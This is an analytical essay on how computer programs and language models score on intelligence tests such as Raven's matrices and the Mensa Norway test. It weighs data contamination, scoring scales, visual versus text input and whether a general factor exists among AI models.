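Researchers who wrote programs for Raven's Progressive Matrices had to decide how to represent the pictures. In *A Computational Model for Solving Problems from the Raven's Progressive Matrices*, Kunda, McGreggor and Goel present an "affine model" that works with the images themselves rather than a list of objects such as "triangle" or "circle". It searches for an operation that turns one cell into its neighbour, such as rotating it, changing its size or adding part of another image. It then applies the same operation to the incomplete row or column and selects the option closest to the result. Lovett and Forbus point out that this fails on distribution-of-three problems, although people find many of these easy. A related "fractal" model divides each image into small parts and calculates a transformation for each.

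*Solving Raven's IQ-tests*, by Ragni and Neubert, describes a program built in ACT-R, a general computer model of the human mind with separate modules for seeing, remembering and keeping track of goals. The program receives each problem as a list of objects with values for attributes such as shape, size, colour and rotation. If a triangle turns from 0 to 45 to 90 degrees along the first row, the program stores those three values and retrieves the fact that each is 45 more than the last. If the bottom row starts with 90 and 135, the missing triangle must be at 180 degrees. The program uses the five types of rule that Carpenter and her colleagues had identified.

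In *An Anthropomorphic Method for Progressive Matrix Problems*, Strannegård, Cirillo and Ström (2013) describe a program that uses strategies reported by successful human solvers. It constructs the missing figure without looking at the answer options, so it cannot improve its chances by ruling out implausible ones. Lovett and Forbus describe an earlier version by Cirillo and Ström that had seven strategies for finding patterns and could recognise five types of shape.

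Lovett and Forbus's program compares images by matching their relations. If a circle contains a dot in one cell and a square contains a star in the next, it can match the circle with the square because each contains something. The program describes how the cells change along each of the first two rows and compares the two descriptions. If the descriptions don't match well, it looks for another way to describe the rows. If the cells of a row are hard to match, it can also break shapes into edges and regroup the edges. It then infers the missing figure or, if that fails, tries each answer option.

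| Program | Problems solved | Comparable human performance | What the developers supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affine model | 33 to 38 of 60 | Children aged 9 to 11 | Image operations |
| Fractal model | 50 of 60 | 41st percentile of American adults | Image operations |
| Program based on reported strategies | 28 of 36 | IQ of about 100 | Geometric descriptions of the figures, shape types, strategies |
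| ACT-R model | 66 of 72 | Above average | Lists of objects and attributes, grouping of objects, rules, number facts |
| Analogy model | 56 of 60 | 75th percentile of American adults | Redrawn problems divided into objects, methods of comparison |

The results are not fully comparable. The 36 problems are the three harder sets of the Standard version. Ragni and Neubert used their own equivalents of those problems and of the 36 in the main set of the Advanced version. The two image-based programs needed the least help with the pictures and solved a smaller share of the problems than the ACT-R and analogy models.

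The analogy model's score, at the 75th percentile for American adults, corresponds to an IQ of about 110. The comparison favors the model, because Lovett and Forbus used norms from 1993 and scores on the test tend to rise over time. Forty students at their university did slightly worse than the model, with results equivalent to 54 out of 60. Northwestern Engineering's *Making A.I. Systems that See the World as Humans Do* announced that the model "performs at human levels on a standard intelligence test", but does not mention that people had to redraw each problem and mark where one object ended and the next began.

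There is still good evidence that the analogy model resembles human reasoning. The four problems it failed were among the six hardest for American test takers. Lovett and Forbus also switched off parts of the program to see which problems it could no longer solve, and found that people, too, had more trouble with problems that required regrouping shapes or comparing the first and last cells of a row. Four such factors, including the number of changing elements, explained 67% of the variation in difficulty across 31 problems. But one problem that the program solved easily is surprisingly hard for people, probably because its answer contains overlapping patterns that appear nowhere in the grid.

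Ragni and Neubert had to choose between making their program imitate people and getting the highest score. With realistic forgetting and random noise, the program's error rates correlated 0.7 with those of human test takers. To solve 66 of the 72 problems, they removed the noise and some other human limitations, and let the program keep track of 32 objects it had already looked at instead of the usual 4. Two of the six remaining problems needed rules that would have been useful nowhere else. They left those rules out because they wanted a program with general rules, but a developer who cared only about the score could have added both.

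### Number series above IQ 140

The highest IQ score among these programs was on number series problems. In *An Anthropomorphic Method for Number Sequence Problems*, Strannegård, Amirghasemi and Ulfsbäcker (2013) tested a program called Asolver on the number series from the PJP IQ test. Asolver scored above IQ 140. The widely used mathematics programs Mathematica and Maple scored below 100 on the same problems.

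Asolver has a built-in stock of patterns and a simple model of the limits of human thinking, which it uses to discard patterns that would require too much mental work from a person. This saves time. It also suits the tests, because designers choose series whose rule people are likely to find, so a program that searches only among such rules has an advantage over one that can handle far more mathematics.

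This result is a problem for premise 1, that general intelligence is the capacity to process information. Mathematica and Maple can do calculations far beyond any test taker, but Asolver, which was deliberately limited to human-sized patterns, easily beat them. A high score depended on looking for the right patterns, and Asolver's developers had chosen many of those patterns themselves.

### Neural networks and the RAVEN dataset

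A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers until the network answers many examples correctly, so a programmer does not need to write its rules. Raven's test has far too few problems for this, so researchers wrote programs that generate new ones. *I-RAVEN-X* (Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues, 2025) explains that RAVEN, a dataset from 2019, was one of the first to make large-scale training possible.

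Networks soon did very well on problems like those in their training data, in some cases better than people. But Say Eren, Ezquerro and Özdenizci (2026) report in *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* that Hu and colleagues trained a network on RAVEN that saw only the eight answer options and never the grid. It came close to the best accuracy anyone had achieved on the dataset.

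The cause was the way the generator made wrong answers. It took the correct answer and changed one attribute at a time. Here is a simplified version with four options:

| Option | Size | Colour | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Large | Black | Square |
| B | Small | Black | Triangle |
| C | Large | Black | Triangle |
| D | Large | White | Triangle |

Three of the four options are large, three are black and three are triangles. Only option C has the most common value in every column, so the generator must have made the others from it. A network can learn this shortcut without learning anything about progressions or distributions of three, and its score would look like evidence of reasoning.

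Hu and colleagues also produced a corrected dataset, I-RAVEN, in which the options alone no longer reveal the answer. For instance, the eight options can be all the combinations of two sizes, two colours and two shapes. Each value then appears four times, so someone who sees only the options has to guess.

Even without this flaw, success on generated problems often depends on how closely the test resembles the training data. In a study by Say Eren and colleagues, networks with nearly perfect scores on another large dataset, Procedurally Generated Matrices, fell close to chance when, for example, the test used values outside the training range or applied the rules to an attribute that the training problems had not used in that way. A person who understands that size increases along a row would hardly be confused if colour increased instead.

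Researchers have made progress by separating the recognition of objects from reasoning about them. Say Eren and colleagues built a system that first divides each image into objects and then works only with the relations between them. If it learns the relation "these two are the same" from one set of shapes, it can apply it to shapes it has never seen. The system was competitive with the best earlier systems on several tests of this ability, with up to 52% fewer adjustable parameters.

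The program's reasoning part consists entirely of lookup tables. Unlike Block's table of finished answers, these tables are small and store how to respond to combinations of features, so they can help solve problems that nobody has listed in advance. Knowing whether a system uses lookup tables therefore doesn't tell us whether it reasons.

### Psychometric AI and the review of thirty models

In 1973, the AI pioneer Allen Newell complained that psychologists were studying many small pieces of human thinking without putting them together. One remedy he proposed was to build a single program that could take a complete intelligence test, such as the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, and understand the instructions for each part.

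Bringsjord and Schimanski (2003), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, turned this idea into a research programme called psychometric AI. They argued that AI is, or should largely be, the attempt to build systems that do well on established tests of mental ability. Their laboratory's robot, PERI, could assemble coloured blocks into a required design, a task from the Wechsler test. In the same year, Sanghi and Dowe tried to discredit the use of IQ tests for machines.

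Since the 1980s, critics have objected that programmers have to prepare a machine specially for each task in an IQ test. *Psychometric artificial intelligence* (2011) accepts this objection for narrow tests, such as sets of geometric analogies, but argues that it doesn't apply to broad ones. In the Wechsler test, an examiner may ask why car tyres are made of rubber instead of plastic, and there are too many questions of this sort for a programmer to prepare for each one. Psychometric artificial intelligence also covers tests of creativity and mechanical ability. So even researchers who define machine intelligence by test scores would not accept a program that solves only matrix problems, because they want solid performance on all the established tests.

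Hernández-Orallo and colleagues reviewed about thirty programs, from ANALOGY to Spaun, a simulated brain with 2.5 million artificial neurons. Half had appeared since 2011, so interest was growing quickly. Very few of the programs handled more than one kind of test. One that did was gErl, a learning system that could solve Raven's matrices, letter series and odd-one-out problems. Many developers had built part or most of the solution into their programs.

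Widening the range of questions does not by itself solve the problem. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warn of the "big switch" approach, in which a small program identifies the type of question and passes it to a program specialised for that type. The Perl program does this on a small scale, using keywords to identify the type. Developers could keep adding specialised programs until the whole system passed a broad test, even though each one could answer only one type of question.

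The reviewers recommend programs that generate fresh problems of many different kinds, including new kinds made by combining old ones. A switch, which sends each question to a specialized solver, cannot handle a kind of question that its developers did not foresee. The reviewers also consider it uninformative to compare a program's total score with human scores, because people are general-purpose systems and most of these programs can solve only one type of problem.

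### Whether the method matters

Defenders of premise 3 can reply that a program's method doesn't change whether it solved the problem. A calculator multiplies even though engineers built the method into it, and Deep Blue beat the world chess champion. People also come to a test with years of schooling and practice, and they don't lose marks for it. It would be unfair to stop giving a program credit as soon as we understand how it works.

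If premise 3 is only about scores, this reply is good enough. Asolver scored above 140 on its number series, and some networks have outscored people on generated matrices. A critic who says that these systems didn't really solve the problems needs to explain what else solving them would involve.

But the reply covers only the work the program itself did. One of the hardest parts of some Raven's problems is seeing which marks belong together. Ragni and Neubert supplied this grouping with each problem, and they acknowledge that it made some problems easier for their program than for people. Their program solved 66 problems, but part of the work a human test taker must do had been done for it. The network that saw only the answer options had no such help, but it was solving a different problem from the one on the page.

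The reply also leaves out the purpose of scoring these tests. Psychologists use the scores to estimate how well a person will do on other tasks, which works because people who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others (the positive manifold). The two programs from Strannegård's group show that this works poorly for narrow systems. The one for number series scored above IQ 140 and the one for matrices scored about 100, but neither could attempt the other's problems. A programmer could join them with a switch, but would still have to write a third program to complete verbal analogies.

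## How current AI models score on intelligence tests

ChatGPT and Claude are language models, which are neural networks that companies train on huge amounts of text and often images. They can attempt almost any question a user types, and nobody programmed them specifically to solve matrix problems. The same model can continue a number series, define a word and take a matrix test, so a high score from a language model is better evidence for premise 3 than the score of a program that can only do number series.

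ChatGPT's early results were uneven. In Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here’s What I Discovered*, a psychologist describes giving it verbal parts of the Wechsler test and leaving out the non-verbal parts because it had no eyes, ears or hands. ChatGPT got the maximum score on Similarities, where test takers explain what two things have in common, and on Information, which covers general knowledge. NetEase's *门萨智商测试被AI考爆了！151满分登顶，99.97%人类被碾压* (2026), a Chinese news report on AI and IQ tests, puts ChatGPT's verbal IQ in 2023 at 155, above 99.9% of people. Yet it could not tell the psychologist the first name of the father of Sebastian's children.

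Also in 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu wrote matrix problems in digits so that the language model GPT-3 could read them. GPT-3 outscored college students on most types of problem. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell replied with letter puzzles, such as changing i j k l in the same way that a b c d becomes a b c e. When they reordered the alphabet, people still did well but the models did much worse, which suggested that the models relied on familiar sequences. Webb's group answered that the models had trouble counting positions in an unfamiliar alphabet, and that GPT-4 could solve the puzzles when it could write and run code. Those models are now out of date, but the same doubts about whether scores depend on familiar material and the form of the problem apply to newer models.

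### Tracking AI's two tests

Many of the IQ scores in news stories about AI come from Tracking AI, a website run by the journalist Maxim Lott. According to NetEase, he tests more than 30 models every week and reports each model's average over its last seven runs. He uses one public test and one set of unpublished questions.

The public test is an online test from Mensa Norway, the Norwegian branch of a society for people with high IQs. People have 25 minutes to solve its 35 visual puzzles, which are similar to Raven's. Mensa Norway reports only scores between 85 and 145 and warns that the test does not replace a professional one.

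Some models receive each puzzle as pictures, and others receive a written description. A description such as "a circle with a dot in the upper left" helps the model because the person who wrote it has already decided which marks belong together. Ragni and Neubert gave their program the same kind of help.

Anyone can look up the public test, so a model's training data may include its questions and answers. NetEase's article prints question 33, one of the hardest, and later gives the answer, which future models may read in training. Lott wrote the second set to deal with this problem. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI’s Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test* reports that he kept the questions offline, where companies could not collect them as training data. TAO Daily reports that the set has 100 questions.

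Lott has to send the unpublished questions to the companies' models every time he runs the test, so they are not completely secret. Keeping them off the internet also makes the scores harder to interpret. An IQ requires a norm sample, but each person who takes the test makes it less secret, so the IQ scale for the unpublished questions is probably based on fewer people than the scale for an ordinary intelligence test.

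### How 35 answers become an IQ of 151

The scores that journalists have reported for the public test fit a simple formula:

IQ = 46 + 3 × number of correct answers.

| Correct answers | IQ by the formula | Who scored this |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | The weakest models in early 2024 |
| 13 | 85 | GPT-4, March 2024 |
| 25 | 121 | OpenAI's o1, September 2024 |
| 33 | 145 | GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026 |
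| 35 | 151 | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |

The GPT-4 result comes from Best of AI's *AIs ranked by IQ; AI passes 100 IQ for first time* (2024), the o1 result from The Deep Dive, and the others from NetEase. For the models at 145, the number of correct answers is inferred from the formula. Every question is worth three points, regardless of difficulty, and a score of 100 takes 18 correct answers. NetEase compares the six correct answers behind a score of 64 to filling in the sheet with closed eyes, so an IQ of 64 here can mean no understanding.

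People and models get their scores on different scales. Mensa Norway's scale stops at 145, which a person should reach with 33 correct answers, so someone with 34 or 35 also gets 145. Lott extends the scale for models, giving them 148 for 34 correct answers and 151 for 35. A model that answers all 35 questions correctly therefore scores six points higher than a person who does the same.

The IQ score of 151 that made headlines in September 2026 was a perfect score on the public test. According to NetEase, Claude Fable 5.1 and a version of GPT-6 Astra that reads the pictures had answered all 35 questions correctly in each of their last seven runs. If IQ scores follow a bell curve, about one person in 3,000 scores above 151, so NetEase compares the models with the top 2.7 million people in the world.

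This comparison depends too much on the last question. Only about one person in 1,500 scores above 148, and at that level a single extra correct answer makes a score look twice as rare. Norm samples include almost no one who scores that high, and Thompson (2021) cautions in *AI + IQ testing (human vs AI)* that IQ scales become unreliable at the extremes.

The best models had nearly reached the highest score the public test can give well before September 2026. Analytics Vidhya's *IQ of AI* (2025) reported 147 for GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, and CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* reported 150 for a later model. A single run cannot score 150, but seven runs average 150.1 if five are perfect and two have one mistake each. The rise from 147 to 151 amounts to little more than one extra correct answer. The models may have improved a great deal in that time, but the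 test has no harder questions that could measure the improvement.

Memorised answers could explain some of the perfect scores, but not the whole pattern. NetEase reports that nearly every model got the first ten questions right, while only five solved question 35 and only two solved question 33. If the models were recalling memorised answers, question 33 should have been no harder than question 1. Most of them had therefore not memorised the full answer key, though some may have remembered parts of it.

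### Scores on unpublished questions

The unpublished set gives a better idea of how much familiarity with the questions helps. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* reported that o3, a leading model in 2025, scored 136 on the public test but 116 on the unpublished one. On the bell curve, a score of 136 is higher than about 99% of people's scores, and 116 is higher than about 86%.

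The gap could come from memorisation of the published questions, but the unpublished questions might also be harder, or Lott's scale for them stricter. The two scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. A fair test would give both sets to people who had seen neither. If they also scored 20 points lower on the unpublished questions, the gap would not be evidence of memorisation.

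The strongest result came in July 2026. ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026) reported these scores on the unpublished set:

| Model | IQ | Share of people below this score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra | 136 | 99.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 130 | 97.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna Max and Claude 4.8 Opus | About 117 to 123 | 87% to 94% |

The percentages come from the bell curve, on which a score of 136 is 2.4 standard deviations above the average. About 2.3% of people reach 130, not about 1% as ifeng's *GPT-5.6智商首破130天才线！比99%人类聪明* (2026) claims.

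Several models from two companies scored far above 100 on this set of questions, which Lott had not published. ETtoday calls GPT-5.6 the first language model to pass 130 on the set. That may be wrong, because Aigazine's *AI models hit 98th percentile*, apparently an earlier report, describes an AI system that outperformed 98% of people on an offline test, which corresponds to an IQ of about 131.

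The exact percentile is much less certain. Tracking AI publishes no error margins, according to TAO Daily. A true score five points below 136 would be at the 98th percentile, and one five points above would be at the 99.7th. GPT-5.6's score would have to be 36 points too high for its true score to equal the human average.

DoNews' *ClaudeFable5.1* says that a new confidential test also confirmed the reasoning ability behind September's perfect scores. The result would be useful because the public test can no longer distinguish between the best models, while harder questions could.

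### Pictures and words

Until recently, a model's score depended heavily on whether it received the puzzles as text or as pictures. Voronoi's *Comparing the IQ of AI Models* (2025), a ranking based on Tracking AI's data, gave o3 an IQ of 135 when it read them as text. A blog post by Mr Branding (2025) on what appears to be the same ranking gives the picture-reading version of o3 an IQ of 86. By the formula above, those scores correspond to about 30 and 13 correct answers. The picture-reading version of GPT-4o scored 63, which is no better than guessing.

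Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) studied this difference more closely in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. They tested ten models, nearly all from 2025, on 140 picture problems from the RAVEN dataset and 200 text problems of their own. In the text problems, each cell contains a string of letters, digits or symbols instead of a figure. One rule might make each string two characters longer than the one before, and another might require an even number of capital letters.

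The models answered the text problems in two formats. In one they chose from eight options, and in the other they wrote their own string, which a program checked against the rules. Nine people also tried 15 text problems in each format. The human result for the picture problems comes from the RAVEN paper.

| | Pictures, eight options | Text, eight options | Text, own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 81% | 43% | 44% |
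| GPT-5 | 28% | 54% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22% | 56% | 39% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 10% | 69% | 56% |

The models' picture scores are averages over seven layouts, such as a single shape in the centre or two shapes side by side. Qwen3-VL did best of the ten models tested on pictures, solving 49% of the problems, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 40%. Three models did no better than guessing, which would give 12.5%. These scores are especially poor given that RAVEN's answer options often reveal which one is correct.

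The text results with eight options suggest that the models are better than people at matrix problems, while the picture results suggest the opposite. The two sets of problems have different rules, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the pictures. People may find the text problems hard because they have to count characters, and those who took them rated the mental effort at 6.5 out of 7. With only nine people, the human average could easily be off by ten points, so GPT-5's 54% is weak evidence of an advantage.

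Some of the models' mistakes were basic misreadings. In one picture problem, GPT-5 missed a simple local pattern and described a nonexistent combination of whole rows. In a text problem, the answer had to contain five lower-case vowels and four capitals. GPT-5 treated the requirement as six vowels of any kind and answered "aeiOuEsTH", which has only four lower-case vowels. Other mistakes came from looking for the wrong kind of rule. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, looked for an arithmetic progression in string lengths when the rule concerned types of character.

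Telling the models which patterns to look for made no significant difference. Four models did better on text problems with eight options when the researchers switched off their step-by-step reasoning, perhaps because reasoning for longer made them more likely to be misled by wrong options. But NetEase credits step-by-step reasoning with raising o1's score above 120 in 2024, so whether it helps seems to depend on the model and the form of the problem.

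Haznitrama and colleagues found a similar weakness in a spatial memory test. Test takers open boxes to find hidden tokens, and should avoid boxes that they know cannot contain one. The score is the share of tokens found, multiplied by the share of guesses that were not avoidable mistakes. Models could see a record of all their earlier moves, so they did not have to remember them. These are results for the hard version, with twelve boxes and two kinds of token:

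| | Text | Pictures | Pictures with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who could see earlier moves | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 0.005 | 0.27 |

The added text raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99, although it contained only information already in the pictures. GPT-5's difficulty was in using that information when it came from pictures. People did about equally well in every form. They made more mistakes without the record of earlier moves, and all of them attributed this to forgetting.

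The models did best on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which psychologists use to assess flexible thinking. More models reached the human range on this test than on the other two. The test taker matches cards by colour, shape or number and works out the current rule by being told "correct" or "incorrect". The rule then changes without warning. In the picture version, the weaker models often found the right rule and then stopped following it, or returned to a rule that had already failed.

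Later models have at least partly overcome the problem with pictures. In July 2026, the picture-reading versions of GPT-5.6 also scored 136 on Lott's unpublished questions, according to ETtoday, and GPT-6 Astra achieved its perfect score in September from the pictures themselves. These results are strong evidence that the best models no longer need matrix problems described to them, but not that they have caught up on spatial memory or other visual tests.

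### Different settings, different scores

A single AI product can score differently on an intelligence test depending on its mode. PsyPost describes a study in which researchers tested a chatbot in creative, precise and balanced modes. The creative mode did best on analogies, the precise mode did especially well on strict logical sequences, and the balanced mode had the lowest overall score.

The researchers also built a team in which one copy of the AI answered, a second criticised the answer and a third suggested a revision, then the first tried again. The scores varied considerably with the modes they combined. A person advised by two others during the Wechsler test would not get a valid IQ score, because the people in the norm sample worked alone.

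It is less clear what should count as outside help for a machine. A team of copies might be a sensible way to use a model, and its result can show what the whole system can do, but the score should be reported as the team's. Even without teams, models that share a product name can score very differently. GPT-5.6 Luna Max scored at least 13 points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on the unpublished set.

### Which claims hold

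The best current language models score above the average person on matrix tests. They do so on unpublished questions as well as public ones, and with pictures as well as text, though good evidence for pictures dates only from 2026. The same is not true of every model or every intelligence test, and results from older models do not show how well the newest ones would do on the tests that Haznitrama and colleagues used.

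The scores do not support the claim that AI is more intelligent than 99% of people. GPT-5.6 scored at the 99th percentile on one journalist's set of abstract puzzles, if his scale is accurate. A psychologist would not make such a broad claim about a person from one such test, and a language model's abilities can be far more uneven than a person's. For example, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that newer versions of the two models with perfect scores fell short of the standard the research group Epoch AI sets for its employees.

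Premise 3 is therefore true if "people" means the average person, but false if it means everyone. If Lott's scale is right, about one person in 122, or roughly 65 million people worldwide, would score above 136. The best models answer all 35 questions on the public test correctly, so anyone who does the same ties with them. To show that a machine far exceeds the best human solvers, a test would need problems that the machine solves and those people fail.

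## Whether a test score means the same for a machine as for a person

Psychologists expect someone who scores 130 on a matrix test to do fairly well on other mental tests too, because a century of data on people supports this. The best AI models now reach such scores, but the data come from people, so drawing the same conclusion about a machine requires a further argument.

### Detterman's challenge

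In February 2011, IBM's program Watson won the television quiz show Jeopardy!, and many people took this as a milestone for artificial intelligence. Detterman (2011), the psychologist who edited the journal *Intelligence*, proposed a better test in *A challenge to Watson*. He offered to have experts construct a new set of intelligence tests that would give any computer an actual IQ score.

Detterman's challenge had two levels. At the first, programmers could give the computer data and then write procedures for organising them. At the second, they had to supply every algorithm before the computer received any data, and the computer had to organise the information itself, as people do. Detterman thought that only a computer that passed the second level could be called truly intelligent.

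The second level excludes most programs written for intelligence tests, because their developers studied the questions first and built in suitable rules. Language models come much closer to meeting it, because their developers write a general learning procedure, and training organises the text without anyone adding rules for matrix problems. But the training text may contain the test questions, and companies adjust their methods after seeing how earlier models scored. Outsiders usually cannot check how much either contributed to a result.

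Dowe and Hernández-Orallo replied that someone had already taken up the challenge. The Perl program of 2003, a student project that took a quarter of a semester, had passed several IQ tests, including some its programmer had not seen. They agreed with Detterman that intelligence tests are a better guide than chess or quiz shows. They also agreed that his experts could easily have found tests the program would fail. But programmers would then improve the program, and the experts would have to look for new tests.

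They compared this to the CAPTCHA, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated programs. A CAPTCHA is useful only while people can read the letters and programs cannot, so website owners have to replace it when programs learn to read them. Nobody thinks that reading distorted letters is a sign of high intelligence. If the experts chose tests because machines failed them, the tests would distinguish people from machines for a while but would have no particular connection with intelligence.

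Detterman could have avoided this problem by choosing a broad set of tests in advance and keeping to it. But even his second level may be too easy. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo report that in early trials of a test meant for both people and machines, some simple algorithms outscored people on varied, randomly generated tasks that were new to them.

### What test designers take for granted

Designers of intelligence tests leave out questions that everyone gets right, so their tests hardly examine the abilities that nearly all people share, such as noticing that an answer makes no sense. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo point out that some of these abilities appear only in tests for young children, people with intellectual disabilities or animals. A machine may score 130 even though it lacks several of these abilities, all of which a person with the same score almost certainly has.

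Besold, Hernández-Orallo and Schmid (2015), in *Can machine intelligence be measured in the same way as human intelligence?*, distinguish two requirements for a test of machine intelligence. Passing must be necessary for intelligence, meaning that every intelligent machine would pass, and sufficient, meaning that every machine that passes is intelligent. The argument that superintelligence already exists needs only sufficiency, because its evidence for intelligence is high scores.

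Some of the objections that Besold and colleagues discuss concern only whether passing a test is necessary for intelligence. An intelligent machine might fail because it cannot read the pictures or understand the instructions. A clever animal would fail for the same reason, which is why researchers test animals with rewards instead of instructions. These objections explain why a machine might score too low, so they don't weaken an argument based on high scores.

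Practice is a problem for that argument because it improves people's scores only to a limited extent, while programmers can prepare a machine so thoroughly that it does well on the test but can do nothing else.

An IQ is also hard to interpret for a machine because it is a rank in a reference population, and nobody knows what the reference population of machines would be. It might include every pocket calculator, a million copies of one language model, or only the models released this year. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo call the idea of an average machine "ridiculous". Testers can apply human norms to machines, but these norms don't cover scores that people never get. Besold and colleagues ask what it would mean for a machine to have an IQ of 20 or 524.

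The difficulty of a question also depends on the population taking the test. A person who solves the hardest questions has nearly always solved the easy ones, but programmers could write a program that solves the hardest and fails the easy ones. Language models seem to be more like people in this respect, because most of them solved the easy puzzles on Mensa Norway's test and failed the hardest.

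Spearman argued that it doesn't matter what questions a test contains as long as its scores correlate highly with the general factor. If he was right, we could judge machines by the tasks that correlate most with that factor in people, and treat success at other tasks as mere specialisation.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo tested this idea against what machines could do in 2012. Arithmetic has a fairly low correlation with the general factor, and machines are excellent at it, as the idea predicts. But continuing a series has a very high correlation, and a small program could do that well too. Reading distorted letters presumably has a very low correlation, since people do it without thinking, yet programs found it hard. So a task's correlation with the general factor in people was a poor guide to how much intelligence a machine needed for it. Besold and colleagues add that people who react faster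 tend to have higher test scores, but ranking computers by how fast they respond to a light would be pointless.

### Measurement invariance

Psychologists face a milder version of this problem whenever they compare two groups of people, such as native speakers of a language and recent immigrants. They ask whether the test has measurement invariance, which means that it relates to the ability in the same way in both groups. If it does, two people with the same amount of the ability have the same chance of getting any given score, whichever group they belong to:

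P(score | ability, group) = P(score | ability).

A simple model shows what can go wrong. Suppose that

score = a + b × ability + chance,

where a is the score that someone with zero ability would get on average and b is the number of points that each unit of ability adds. Invariance requires a and b to be the same in both groups.

If ability runs from 0 to 10 and a test score equals a + b × ability, with a = 20 and b = 4 for people, then a person who scores 48 has an estimated ability of 7. If practice on a million matrix problems has given a program 24 extra points without improving its reasoning, then a is 44 for the program, and a score of 48 indicates an ability of only 1. The human formula would therefore overestimate the program's ability by six units.

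If b were zero, no correction could recover ability from the score. An example is a program that has stored the answer key, which would get the same score however well or badly it could reason.

To check for invariance, psychologists give several tests to many members of both groups and compare the estimates of a and b for each test. Comparing people with machines would require a sample of machines, and there is no agreed population of machines to draw it from. Researchers can still check whether a single program's other abilities are roughly what they would expect from its score.

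Imagine that a student and a program give the same answers on a matrix test, and both get an IQ of 130. The student compared neighbouring cells, found the rules one at a time and worked out the missing cell. The program had trained on a million computer-generated matrix problems, and it chose the option that made the grid look most like the completed grids in its training data.

If a second test correlates with the matrix test among people, the best prediction for someone with a matrix IQ of 130 is

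expected IQ on the second test = 100 + correlation × (130 − 100).

The correlations and scores in this table are invented.

| Second test | Correlation among people | Expected IQ | Nora | Gridder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix problems with unfamiliar kinds of rule | 0.8 | 124 | 126 | No better than guessing |
| Verbal analogies | 0.6 | 118 | 121 | Cannot take the test |
| Mental arithmetic | 0.5 | 115 | 108 | Cannot take the test |
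| Following a new set of instructions | 0.4 | 112 | 115 | Cannot take the test |

Nora and Gridder gave identical answers on the test. The predictions for Nora are off by a few points, which is usual for predictions about people, but the predictions for Gridder are useless.

Unlike Gridder, language models can attempt every test in the table, but a matrix score can still badly understate or overstate their abilities. The picture-reading version of GPT-4o scored 63 on Mensa Norway's puzzles. Few people with that score could answer university-level science questions or write a working computer program, but GPT-4o could do both. Its score was low mainly because it was poor at reading the pictures.

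### A general factor among AI models

In 2012, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo thought it was unclear whether machines had a general factor. Companies have since released hundreds of language models that can take the same tests, so researchers now have something like a population to study. Krakauer collected the scores of 39 models, released between 2019 and 2025, on 14 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems. He treated the models as test takers and the benchmarks as tests.

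More than half of the possible scores were missing, because companies stop reporting old benchmarks and early models were never tested on the new ones. Nineteen models had scores on all five core benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. The correlations between benchmarks were all positive. The first principal component, which Krakauer treats as the models' general factor, explained 90% of the variation between models. Krakauer gives 40 to 60% as the usual range for people.

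He then left out the science benchmark, which few early models had taken, and analysed four periods separately.

| Period | Models | Variation explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer thinks the fall happened because companies began to specialise. In 2023 they were all training ever larger models in much the same way, so the models improved at everything together. Later, some concentrated on step-by-step reasoning, and others on programming or tool use.

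That may be right, but the last figure is very weak evidence for it. Krakauer checked his results against chance by shuffling the scores 10,000 times. With seven models, about one shuffle in twenty produced a first component of 64% or more. Chance would produce one that large even more often with four models, as in the last period, so the 64% figure is compatible with no general factor in that period. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few for his statistical test. The five-benchmark set gives somewhat better evidence, since the first component's share fell from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third, but each period contained only seven models.

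He also argues that there are trade-offs beneath the general factor. After he removed the first component, seven of the ten correlations between the five benchmarks became negative, and the average was −0.24. Arithmetic alone would produce an average close to this. The first component gives the five benchmarks almost equal weight, so what remains of a model's five scores must add up to about zero, and a high remainder on one benchmark has to come with low remainders on others. If the remainders vary by similar amounts, their average correlation is −1 ÷ (5 − 1) = −0.25, whatever the models are like. The two correlations that stayed clearly positive are more informative. They were between competition mathematics and advanced science, and between school arithmetic and programming.

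A general factor can also appear because newer models are better than older ones. In this invented example, a company releases one model a year and tests it on mathematics and law. The trend is the straight line that best fits the scores over time.

| Year | Mathematics trend | Mathematics score | Law trend | Law score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 28 |
| 2023 | 40 | 35 | 45 | 51 |
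| 2024 | 60 | 55 | 60 | 54 |
| 2025 | 80 | 85 | 75 | 77 |

The correlation between the two scores is 0.94, and the first component explains 97% of the variation. This strong general factor comes entirely from the trend over time. The differences from the trend are 5, −5, −5 and 5 in mathematics and −2, 6, −6 and 2 in law, and their correlation is zero. A model that is unusually good at mathematics for its year is therefore no more likely than any other to be unusually good at law.

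Krakauer removed the trend from his real data in the same way. The first component of the core set then explained 77% of the variation, down from 90%, so steady improvement accounts for part of the factor but far from all of it.

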